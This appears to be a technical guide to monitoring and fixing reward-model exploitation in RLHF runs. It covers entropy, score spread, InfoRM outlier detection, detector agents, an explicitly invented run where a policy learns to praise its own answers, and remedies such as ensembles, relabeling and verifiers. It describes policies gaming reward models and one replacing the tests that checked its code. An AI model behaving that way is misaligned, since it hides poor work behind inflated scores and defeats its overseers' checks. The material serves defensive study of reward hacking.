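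A sharp rise in truncation or repetition is strong evidence of trouble. In the failed distillation run described earlier, nearly every answer hit the length limit by the end. A slow rise in length is much more ambiguous, because the extra text can be useful detail or padding. One way to tell is to look only at pairs where the new answer and the starting policy's answer are about equally long. If the new policy wins overall but not among these pairs, the judge is probably rewarding length.

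Truncation can also distort the reward. Reward models like those Huang and colleagues trained produce their score at the end-of-text token. An answer cut off at the length limit has no such token, and the model's output at other positions is almost always negative, so the researchers don't use the score from unfinished answers. In software that does use it, a sudden drop in reward may only mean that more answers are hitting the limit.

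Token entropy is −Σ p ln p, summed over the possible next tokens and averaged over all positions. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69, and a 95% to 5% split gives 0.20. Entropy normally declines slowly and levels off well above zero. A fall toward zero within a few dozen steps is the loss of variety described earlier, while a steep rise can mean the policy is starting to produce nonsense. A lower sampling temperature, easier prompts and a fixed answer format also reduce entropy.

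The policy may phrase the same idea in many ways, so entropy can stay moderate while the content becomes uniform. To catch this, the team can sample eight answers to each of 50 prompts and count the distinct opening lines or conclusions. Low variety alone isn't a reason to stop a run whose independent score is still rising, unless the product needs variety.

### Spread and disagreement of scores

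The spread of rewards, here the average standard deviation of the raw scores within a prompt, usually shrinks slowly as the policy settles.

A new exploit first widens the spread and then narrows it again. If a trick adds b points to the score and a share q of the answers use it, it adds b²q(1 − q) to the variance. Take a trick worth 2 points and scores that otherwise have a standard deviation of 1:

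| Answers using the trick | Standard deviation of scores |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 2% | 1.04 |
| 25% | 1.32 |
| 50% | 1.41 |
| 97% | 1.06 |

A team that measured only at 2% and 97% would see almost none of the bulge. A real skill that the policy has half learned produces the same bulge, so the team has to read some answers from both ends of the range to know whether such a skill is the cause.

Measuring disagreement requires several reward models. The team first standardizes each model's scores, using the mean and standard deviation of that model's scores on the starting policy's answers. It then calculates the standard deviation across models for each answer and averages the results to get the disagreement. In a healthy run, disagreement stays near its starting level. It rises when the policy writes answers that the models' training data didn't determine how to score, but good answers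 of an unfamiliar kind or a change in the prompts can also raise it.

This only works if the models make different mistakes. Models trained on the same comparisons, like the Skywork family described earlier, would probably all score an exploit highly. Reward models trained on different data are more useful, even if they are a little less accurate.

### Outliers inside the reward model

The signals so far use only text, probabilities and scores. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) looks at how a reward model represents an answer internally. Its reward model, InfoRM, has an information bottleneck, a narrow layer that discards information that doesn't help predict people's preferences.

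An encoder first turns the prompt and answer into a mean and a standard deviation for each of 128 or 256 numbers. The model draws a random value for each number from the corresponding normal distribution, and a small network computes the score from these values. Training minimizes

preference loss + β × KL(encoder's distribution ‖ standard normal)

The preference loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and this β is not the KL coefficient of the policy's training objective. The second term penalizes information. For a number with mean m and standard deviation s, the KL is (m² + s² − 1)/2 − ln s. It is zero when m is 0 and s is 1, in which case the number is noise and tells us nothing about the answer. If m is 2 and s is 0.5, the KL is 2.3 nats, which adds 0.23 to the loss at a β of 0.1. A feature will survive training only if it lowers the preference loss by more than that.

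Miao and colleagues then ask how far a new answer lies from the starting policy's answers in this compressed space. They use the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Here, s is the vector for the new answer, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the vectors for the starting policy's answers. The formula measures distance in each direction relative to how much those answers vary in that direction. Suppose they vary with a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another. An answer 2 units away in the first direction has a distance of 1, while an answer 0.5 units away in the second has a distance of 5. In a test with Llama 2 7B, Mahalanobis distance separated exploitative answers from normal ones, while straight-line distance and cosine distance did not.

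If the starting policy's vectors follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each number in the vector. An answer counts as an outlier if, under this distribution, fewer than 1% of the starting policy's answers would lie at least as far out. With 128 numbers, the cutoff is a distance of about 13. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's current answers that are outliers.

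By this definition, about 1% of ordinary answers are outliers. Among 500 answers, a team would expect five outliers and would see 12 or more by chance at about one checkpoint in 200. The real rate is probably higher, because Miao and colleagues remove the most unusual starting answers before estimating μ and Σ, which narrows the distribution and pushes more ordinary answers past the cutoff. They also apply a further mapping to the vectors that makes outliers stand out more. A team should measure the rate on fresh answers from its own starting policy instead of assuming 1%.

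The experiments covered four policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. GPT-4 labeled an answer as exploitative if it was very repetitive, needlessly refused a question or went off topic. These answers were consistently far from the starting policy's answers, while the same trained policies' normal answers stayed close to them. With an ordinary reward model, MOP was low early in training and rose sharply later, but it stayed much lower with InfoRM.

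That sharp rise coincided with the appearance of outliers, but this is little evidence about timing because MOP is a count of outliers. Miao and colleagues don't report how many steps the rise came before or after the drop in the win rate, or how often MOP rose in runs that were fine. The best evidence of useful timing is indirect. With Llama 2 7B, stopping a run when MOP rose gave a better policy than letting it finish or adding a KL penalty. MOP must therefore have risen before most of the damage, at least on the two datasets tested.

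GPT-4's three criteria also describe fairly crude failures. The results don't show whether MOP would catch fluent flattery or a well-written factual error. A policy might also look like an outlier if it learned a better style than the starting policy ever used.

Outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal space did not reliably indicate exploitation, so a team with an off-the-shelf reward model would have to train a separate InfoRM model as a monitor, and should keep it out of the reward. Miao and colleagues also tested a penalty on Mahalanobis distance, which produced low MOP values. Because MOP is based on the same distance that training penalized, those low values are weak evidence that exploitation fell. The survey by Wang and colleagues notes that any measure used as a penalty comes under the same optimization pressure as the reward. It also describes an internal signal that takes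 less compute, the total size of the activations in the policy's final layer, which drops as the policy's responses start to depend less on the prompt.

### Reading the top-scoring answers

Someone reading the highest-scoring answers can notice an exploit that no one thought to measure. Exploits also show up first in these answers. If 2% of all answers use a trick that lifts them into the top 10% by score, then 20% of that top group use it. Reading 50 top answers at each checkpoint, alongside 50 of the starting policy's top answers, takes perhaps an hour or two.

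Good habits, such as ending with a clear summary, also spread among top answers. To check whether a suspicious part improves the answers, the team can delete it and score them again. If the reward model's score drops sharply but an independent judge rates the answers just as highly, the reward model is overrating that part. A reader will also miss errors that take expert knowledge to spot.

Wang, Hao and colleagues tested how well automated readers can find the step at which exploitation begins. To create runs where they knew that step, they built a flaw into the reward. One judge model scored each answer against a rubric, and another checked for a single planted feature. The reward was the first judge's score plus 0.5 if the feature was present. The features were certain words, a warm closing tone, self-praise and a fixed format. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, testing each feature on a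 dataset of general instructions and another of health questions. Six of the eight runs developed the exploit.

The researchers defined the onset as the first step at which the reward exceeded the rubric score by a set amount and a set share of the top-scoring answers contained the feature. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, took the most common result as the reference onset, and kept the range from earliest to latest. The reference onsets fell between steps 68 and 478.

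The detectors saw the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not the two parts of the reward. The new detector, RHDA, is a language model agent that chooses which steps to inspect, counts patterns with its own code and narrows down the onset. The comparison included Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with several models. It also included a simple monitor that judged three answers, with their reasoning, at each of 16 fixed steps. The table adds up the errors over the six runs, in training steps:

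| Detector | Distance from reference onset | Distance from onset range | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 |
| Fixed monitor | 217 | 172 | 3 |
| Fixed monitor with rewards | 300 | 255 | 3 |

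(The errors of the fixed monitors cover only the three runs in which they found anything.)

The best detector was off by 20 steps on average, or by less than 2 if any step within the range counts as correct. It cost about five cents per run. The fixed monitors did badly because a single self-praising answer looks normal until it is compared with earlier answers. Giving these monitors the rewards didn't help.

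These figures are limited evidence about live monitoring, because the detectors searched the log of a finished run. They could find the exploit in late answers, where it was obvious, and trace it back, but a live monitor doesn't have those answers yet. Wang and colleagues also scored only the six runs that contained an exploit and left out the two that didn't, so the false alarm rate on clean runs is unknown. Some of the errors suggest that it could be high. Claude Code with Haiku dated one exploit to step 158, about 300 steps before the planted self-praise took hold, because answers were getting longer. In a live run, that alarm would have interrupted training for the wrong reason.

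In one run, the share of answers with the planted words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps, so a checkpoint every 50 steps could miss the whole transition. In the slowest run, the share took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%.

Exploits tended to start sooner in runs where the planted feature was more strongly associated with successful answers early on. The researchers measured this over the first 60 steps of each run by dividing the odds of finding the feature in successful answers by the odds of finding it in unsuccessful ones. The ratio was 1.02 in the run where the exploit began at step 68 and 0.53 in the run where it began at step 478. A team that suspects a particular exploit could compute this ratio early in its own run, but six runs are too few to use it to forecast when the exploit will start.

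### Telling reward model failure from other faults

When a run goes wrong, the quickest test is to score the bad answers with the reward model. If they score high, the reward model is at fault. If they score low, the policy got worse despite the reward, and the problem is probably in the optimizer or the code.

| Cause | Proxy reward | Independent score | Other signs | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
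| Reward model failure | Keeps rising | Stalls or falls | One pattern spreads among top answers | Score the bad answers |
| Reward has the wrong sign | Raw score falls from the start | Falls | KL grows smoothly | Run one good and one bad answer through the training code |
| Normalization bug | Flat or erratic | Flat or falls | KL grows much faster or slower than planned | Compare raw and normalized scores for one batch |
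| Learning rate too high | Jumps around, then falls | Falls at the same time | KL leaps within a few steps | Restart from a good checkpoint at a lower rate |
| Entropy collapse | Levels off | Levels off or slips | Near-identical answers, almost no spread | Sample eight answers to one prompt |
| Sampling and training software differ | Often breaks suddenly | Falls at the same time | Probability ratios differ from 1 before any update | Compute the same token probabilities in both programs |
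| Weights are frozen | Flat | Flat | KL stays at zero | Compare weights before and after an update |

The team should log the raw reward as well as the normalized one. Many programs subtract the batch average from the reward before each update, so the normalized reward always averages zero and can't show a trend.

A lower learning rate also delays reward model failure, because the policy moves less per step, so the team should compare the runs before and after a restart at equal proxy reward instead of equal step counts. If the independent score starts to fall at about the same proxy reward as before, the learning rate wasn't the main problem.

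Before the first update on a batch, the policy that wrote the answers and the policy in training are the same, so the ratio of their probabilities should be 1 for every token. Huang and colleagues note that dropout changes this ratio. Differences between the software used for generation and training also change it, and low numerical precision can too. A typical log-probability for a short answer is about −80. Near that value, neighboring numbers in the 16-bit format bfloat16 are 0.5 apart, so rounding alone can change a ratio by a factor of up to 1.6. Haque and colleagues saw ratios above a million in the first steps with models under 200 million parameters. They switched to 32-bit numbers and skipped any update whose average ratio exceeded 5.

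They also found the last fault in the table: with some versions of common training libraries, the small set of added weights that was supposed to learn was silently frozen. The policy still wrote answers and the software still computed a loss, but the weights never changed. Such a run can look stable to someone who only watches for KL to rise.

Low entropy doesn't rule out reward model failure, because a policy that has found an exploit may write almost the same answer every time. The scores of the bad answers are still the best guide to whether the reward model has failed.

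### An invented run

The numbers below are made up but consistent with each other. The policy learns to end its answers by praising them, and the reward model scores such answers 2 points too high. At each checkpoint, the team samples answers to 500 held-out prompts, labels 400 pairs of answers from the current policy, and reads the 50 answers that score furthest above their prompt's average.

| Signal | Step 0 | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
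|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Win rate by reward model | 50% | 72% | 82% | 88% | 98% |
| Win rate by independent judge | 50% | 60% | 64% | 61% | 41% |
| Reward model accuracy | 70% | 69% | 67% | 60% | 65% |
| Spread of rewards | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.20 | 0.75 |
| KL (nats) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 19 |
| Average length (tokens) | 300 | 310 | 315 | 325 | 345 |
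| Token entropy | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Self-praise in top 50 answers | 0 | 1 | 8 | 48 | 50 |

At step 100, the run looks fine. The win rate is higher when measured by the reward model than by the judge, but both measures are rising, and one odd answer among 50 is not enough to suggest collapse.

The first warning comes at step 200. Only 2% of all answers contain self-praise, too few to affect the averages, but eight of the top 50 do. The judge's win rate is still rising, so the team shouldn't stop the run yet. Instead, it should delete the self-praise from those eight answers, score them again, and start saving checkpoints every 10 or 20 steps.

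Monitoring should flag a collapse by step 300 at the latest. The judge's win rate has dropped by 3 points, which could easily be noise, but reward model accuracy is 10 points below its baseline, more than sampling error would explain. The spread of rewards has also widened, and nearly all the top answers share the same ending. The best checkpoint is probably around step 200.

This does not show up in KL, which has grown by 4 nats every 100 steps. If one answer in a thousand contained self-praise at the start and a quarter do now, the exploit accounts for only about 1.2 of the 12 nats. Length and entropy have barely changed. By step 400, when KL starts to grow faster, the policy is worse than it was at the start, and reward model accuracy has partly recovered because almost every answer now contains self-praise.

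A team could also set automatic limits based on how much each signal varies between batches from the starting policy. Limits that are too tight will constantly interrupt training. With eight independent signals, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each checkpoint, a run with 40 checkpoints would average about three false alarms. Requiring two signals to cross their limits at the same checkpoint would cut the chance of any false alarm in the whole run to about 10%. Real signals tend to move together, so the true figure would be somewhat higher. In the invented run, this rule would still have stopped training at step 300.

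## What to do when a run starts to fail

If the reward model gives the bad answers high scores, further training will make them more common. The team should stop the run, save the failing checkpoint and its answers for diagnosis, and return to the checkpoint with the best independent score. If that checkpoint is good enough to use, training can end there.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind report, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained policies on a steady supply of new labels and found that earlier algorithms of this kind "tank" after some number of updates. Both taking a checkpoint from before the drop and lowering the learning rate to delay it gave a worse policy than making a small change to the update rule.

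Continuing from the best checkpoint with the same reward model usually leads back to the same exploit. In the invented run above, 2% of the answers at that checkpoint already contain self-praise. Going back further can also help. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested different starting points for each of its four rounds of training. When each round continued from the previous round's final policy, an overoptimized policy did not recover, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. The researchers attribute this to the policy's falling entropy. Averaging the policy's weights with those from the start of the round helped in most runs, but the worst runs still did not recover. Restarting every round from the supervised fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice.

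### Finding the cause

The team can narrow down the cause by measuring the reward model's accuracy on three sets of comparisons. Low accuracy on held-out comparisons from the reward model's own dataset points to too little data or bad labels. If accuracy is good on that set but low on the starting policy's answers to the run's prompts, the problem is probably that those prompts are unlike the ones in the dataset. If accuracy is low only on the current policy's answers, the answers have drifted. With 200 labeled pairs in each set, a difference of less than about 9 percentage points could be chance.

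What counts as low accuracy for a reward model depends on how often the annotators agree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between human annotators at 60% to 75%, so a reward model with 70% accuracy may have little room to improve. Training a second reward model on half the comparisons helps show whether the problem is too little data or bad labels. If the second model is clearly less accurate, more comparisons should help. If it does about as well, the team should check the labels before buying more comparisons.

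### Refitting the reward model on old labels

When answers have drifted, the existing comparisons may still contain some that resemble what the policy writes now. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (July 2025) refits the reward model with more weight on those comparisons. The weight of a comparison is

w = (ratio for the preferred answer) × (ratio for the rejected answer)

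where each ratio is the answer's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the starting policy. If the current policy is three times as likely to write the preferred answer and half as likely to write the rejected one, the weight is 1.5. The probability of the prompt and the annotator's choice don't appear in the formula because they are the same for both policies and cancel.

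Training begins as usual, with one reward model and PPO for 100,000 answers. The software then computes the weights and retrains the reward model with each comparison's loss multiplied by its weight. It also makes the current policy the new reference policy, resets the value function and the optimizer, and runs PPO for another 100,000 answers. The main experiments used up to three such stages, none of which needed new labels.

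The method addresses the earlier problem that even unlimited comparisons from the starting policy may not be enough. Suppose people like 200-word answers best, but the reward model can only learn a straight line, so its score changes by the same amount for every extra word. If the starting policy mostly writes 50 to 150 words, the best line slopes upward, and more comparisons only make the estimate of that slope more precise. Training then pushes the policy past 200 words, where the line should slope downward. Weighting the old comparisons toward the few very long answers would give the line that downward slope. A reward model that could represent the whole curve would not need this weighting, so the method may matter less for large reward models.

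The exact weights are hard to use with limited data. Even when the policy has drifted only 1.84 nats, as far as best-of-16 would take it, a few comparisons get most of the weight. 100,000 weighted comparisons then provide about as much information as 1,500 ordinary ones. If the policy has drifted as far as best-of-1,000 would take it, they provide less information than a single ordinary comparison.

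The researchers therefore flattened the weights drastically by raising them to the power 0.001. A comparison whose exact weight is e^−100 gets about 0.90 instead. They also limited how large a ratio could get, which keeps every weight below 1.003. What they tested on language models is thus a very mild version of the correction they analyzed. These are win rates against reference answers, judged by the gold reward model:

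| Policy and task | Ordinary training | Refitting, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, short chat | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, short chat | 66.1% | 69.5% |

(Only the first row averages several runs.)

With GPT-4.1 Nano as both labeler and judge, the win rate for summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Extra stages raised it further for a while, to 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five in a single run.

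Much of this gain seems to come from moving the reference policy. In a single-run comparison on Pythia 1B, ordinary PPO reached 59.6%, and PPO with the new reference but the original reward model reached 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three, so refitting added about 1 to 4 points, which is close to the variation between runs. The comparison also lacks a reward model refitted with equal weights, so some of the benefit could come from switching to a freshly trained reward model that makes different mistakes.

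The method is still practical to try, since it lengthened a Pythia 1B run on eight GPUs from 549 minutes to 653. It needs the starting policy's probability for every labeled answer, which rules out most public datasets, where other models wrote the answers. It also can't correct for an exploit that is absent from the old comparisons, however heavily it weights them.

### Collecting new labels on current answers

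If the policy is exploiting a gap in the reward model's training data, new comparisons between the current policy's answers can fill that gap. In 2022, Anthropic collected new comparisons and retrained in repeated rounds, after finding that its reward models were unreliable on high-scoring answers, which were rare in their data. Meta later used repeated rounds for Llama 2 and Llama 3.

An exploit is much easier to correct once the policy uses it. If a quarter of current answers contain self-praise, as at step 300 of the invented run, then about 375 of every 1,000 random pairs will have it in exactly one answer. In the simplified reward model described at the start, comparing 1,000 pairs is enough to estimate the weight on self-praise with a standard error of about 0.1, which is small relative to the 2-point error being corrected. If the team waits until 98% of answers contain self-praise,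 only 4% of pairs will differ in this way, so it should pair new answers with the starting policy's instead.

The 2025 experiments on repeated rounds used 1,000 prompts per round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model as the annotator, and Pythia 410M as the policy. First-round policies fell to negative gold scores beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies kept positive scores even at high KL divergence. This held when the reward model used only the newest 1,000 comparisons, so fresh answers helped even without a larger dataset. Using all 4,000 comparisons worked better still. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

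Four rounds took about 35 hours on one GPU for each run, which is modest computation at this scale. Human labels would probably cost far more. The reward model also started with only 1,000 comparisons, very few by the standards of the 2022 experiments, so it had more room to improve than one that started with 100,000 would have.

Asghari and colleagues collected new labels much more often. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy and used a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro in place of human annotators. Their offline baseline collected all its comparisons from the starting policy and fitted one reward model to them. The online method collected 64 comparisons at a time from the current policy and updated the policy and its reward model after each batch.

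The best version also chose which answers to compare. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicted the winner of every pair. The simulated annotator then compared the pair on which their predictions varied most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this policy matched the offline baseline trained on 200,000. Online training with randomly chosen pairs also beat the offline baseline, so the fresh answers accounted for part of the gain.

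Asghari and colleagues prevented the "tanking" by adding a small positive constant to the push that each update gives an answer's probability. Without the constant, the push is proportional to p − 0.5, where p is the reward model's estimate that the answer beats the other one in its pair. If p is 0.6 for one answer, the two answers get pushes of +0.1 and −0.1. A constant of 0.02 would change these to +0.12 and −0.08. The researchers don't explain why this works. Perhaps pushing sampled answers down too hard moves probability to answers that the policy has never tried.

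The same simulator labeled the comparisons and judged the final policies, so the experiment can't show whether the policies learned to exploit it. The projected thousandfold saving at a million labels comes from extending fitted curves and is little more than a guess. Updating after every batch would also be awkward with human labelers, because training would have to wait for them to finish each batch of 64 judgments, about 300 times for 20,000 labels.

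Other recent methods try to keep the reward model current with less retraining or outside labeling. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model through a small trainable component, which avoids retraining the whole network. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) improves the reward model during the run using the policy's own answers. Training a model on its own judgments risks turning its mistakes into training data. *AERO* (2026) guards against this by getting outside labels where several reward models disagree. It lets the ensemble label the rest, but uses the ensemble's labels only to train the policy.

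### Ensembles when data is scarce

Reward models trained on the same small dataset can agree on familiar answers and still disagree elsewhere. An ensemble makes use of that disagreement. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data, changing only the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples. They combined the scores in three ways:

mean = average of the five scores

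worst case = lowest of the five scores

uncertainty-weighted = mean − λ × variance of the five scores

Suppose the five models score a bad answer at 4, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and all score a decent one at 0.8. The bad answer has the higher mean, 1.0 to 0.8. But its worst-case score is 0 and its uncertainty-weighted score, with λ at 0.5, is −0.2, so the decent answer, which scores 0.8 on both measures, ranks higher.

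The policy was Pythia 1.4B, and the proxy reward models in the main tests had 44 million parameters. With best-of-N, ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30%, or 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The two cautious rules prevented overoptimization, but taking the mean did not when labels were noisy. With PPO and noisy labels, the cautious rules needed a KL coefficient of only 0.01 to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. Ensembles still helped when the reward models were larger or had more data.

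Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed the limits of this protection in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task. The 25 reward models for each size and task had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.2 points. They disagreed much more on answers chosen by optimization. On the two tasks with human preference labels, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time.

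Reward models that shared a pretrained base tended to overrate the same answers. This fits the earlier evidence that reward models inherit biases from pretraining, since fine-tuning with another seed still starts from the same pretrained model. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked better, but policies still exploited them by picking up habits that every member rewarded. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats.

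A standard formula shows how much shared errors matter. If k reward models have errors of equal variance and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average error, relative to a single model's, is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

With five models and independent errors, this is 0.2. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 0.84, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.8.

Later work has mostly confirmed the limitation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* found that averaging the reward models from all rounds did no better than using the newest one. Taking the lowest score did almost as well as pooling the data, but only with the larger of two reward model sizes. *RewardUQ* (2026) still describes ensembles as the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that using different seeds or models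 doesn't guarantee different errors. It cites a 2022 experiment in which choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random.

That last result seems to conflict with the success of Asghari and colleagues, whose 100 small networks all shared one base. But their networks included fixed random components that keep their predictions different, and each new label came from the current policy. Disagreement may also be more useful for choosing which pairs to label than for penalizing answers. A pair that the networks disagree about is worth labeling even if they miss other errors, but a policy trained with the penalty will exploit any error they all share.

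Training five 8-billion-parameter reward models would take about 320 GPU hours per epoch at the rate reported for RewardBench 2, and the run would have to score every answer five times. Few teams can afford to pretrain five base models. A practical substitute would be to build the reward models on different model families, preferably with partly different data.

The scores also need a common zero point, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Without one, an ensemble member whose scores all happen to be low would always supply the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with a small penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each training pair near zero.

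### Foreign prompts

The quickest remedy for prompts the reward model can't judge is to leave them out, as NVIDIA did in Nemotron-Cascade. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* selects low-scoring prompts, which doesn't require examining the reward model's data. The ByteDance team had collected five million new prompts, and on about 90% of them the policy's answer outscored a reference answer that should have been hard to beat.

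They kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, after adjusting for differences between domains. A policy of about 150 billion parameters then averaged 35.1 on their harder test set, up from 34.0 when trained on the original prompts alone. With a smaller policy, keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%.

Filtering takes little more than generating and scoring an answer to each prompt. But a high score can also mean that the policy already answers well, so the filter will discard some good prompts. The policy is not trained directly on the removed prompts, but its answers to them can still change as a side effect, so those prompts should stay in the evaluation set.

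If the product has to handle the missing domain, the team needs labels for it. In the earlier calculation, 10,000 code comparisons reduced the error bound as much as 900,000 comparisons in the old proportions. Labeling those 10,000 would take annotators about 830 hours, assuming five minutes each. The argument for labeling a small number of prompts from the missing domain is based more on calculations like this than on controlled tests. These labels can also go out of date if they cover only the starting policy's answers and the policy later moves away from them.

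### Replacing the learned score with a check

In some domains, a program can check whether an answer is right, so the run doesn't need a learned score. The ByteDance system is a hybrid that uses programs, such as code sandboxes, to check some tasks. For other tasks with a known solution, a language model compares the policy's answer with that solution. For open-ended tasks, an ordinary reward model picks the best of several answers written by the starting policy, and the same kind of language model compares the policy's answer with that one.

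Test scores rose throughout training on tasks checked by programs. On tasks where the model had a known solution, they rose until about step 2,800 and then declined. On open-ended tasks, the decline began at about step 2,100. This suggests that a firmer standard of correctness delays exploitation, but the three groups contain different tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks themselves.

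The full recipe combined the prompt filter with early training on coding and mathematics. Human evaluators scored the larger policy 67.6 on average, compared with 64.4 for the baseline, but noticed more problems with how its code displayed. The early emphasis on these checkable tasks added only 0.3 points to the larger policy's average on the harder automated test set.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained DeepSeek-V3 with rule-based rewards wherever rules could check the answer and a learned reward model elsewhere (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives two reasons for avoiding learned reward models on reasoning tasks: policies exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the process.

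DeepSeek still needed a learned reward model for general requests. Its helpfulness model learned from 66,000 comparisons labeled by DeepSeek-V3, none of them on reasoning questions. The team used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because it had found that longer use could lead to exploitation. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while results on Codeforces, a programming competition site, got worse. DeepSeek attributes this kind of failure to biases or inaccuracies in the reward model, and domain mismatch could be part of the explanation.

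Relying only on rules has a drawback, because a verifier trains only the behavior it checks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained without any learned reward, raised its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. But it was much weaker at writing and open-ended questions, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer.

Policies can exploit verifiers too. In the SimHack experiments, a policy could replace the tests that checked its code. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies reward hacking under this kind of reward. If performance improves after a switch to a verifier, the verifier's judgments may not be the cause. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) cites work in which random and even incorrect rewards worked for some models, including Qwen2.5-Math. A short control run with random rewards would show whether this is happening.

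### From sign to remedy

| Observed sign | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy holds on the starting policy's answers but drops on current ones | Answer drift | Label current answers and pool them with the old data. Without a labeling budget, refit with weights and move the reference policy |
| Accuracy is low on held-out comparisons, and clearly lower with half the data | Scarce data | Collect more comparisons. Until then, use an ensemble with a cautious rule |
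| Accuracy is low on held-out comparisons, but about the same with half the data | Bad labels | Recheck a sample of labels |
| Accuracy was low from the start on certain prompts | Foreign prompts | Remove them, or label some if the product needs them |
| Reward rises while results that a program can check fall | The reward model misjudges correctness | Use a verifier on those tasks |
| Every ensemble member scores the bad answers highly | Shared errors | Label pairs in which only one answer contains the exploit |
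| The bad answers score low | Optimizer or code | Leave the reward model alone and debug the run |
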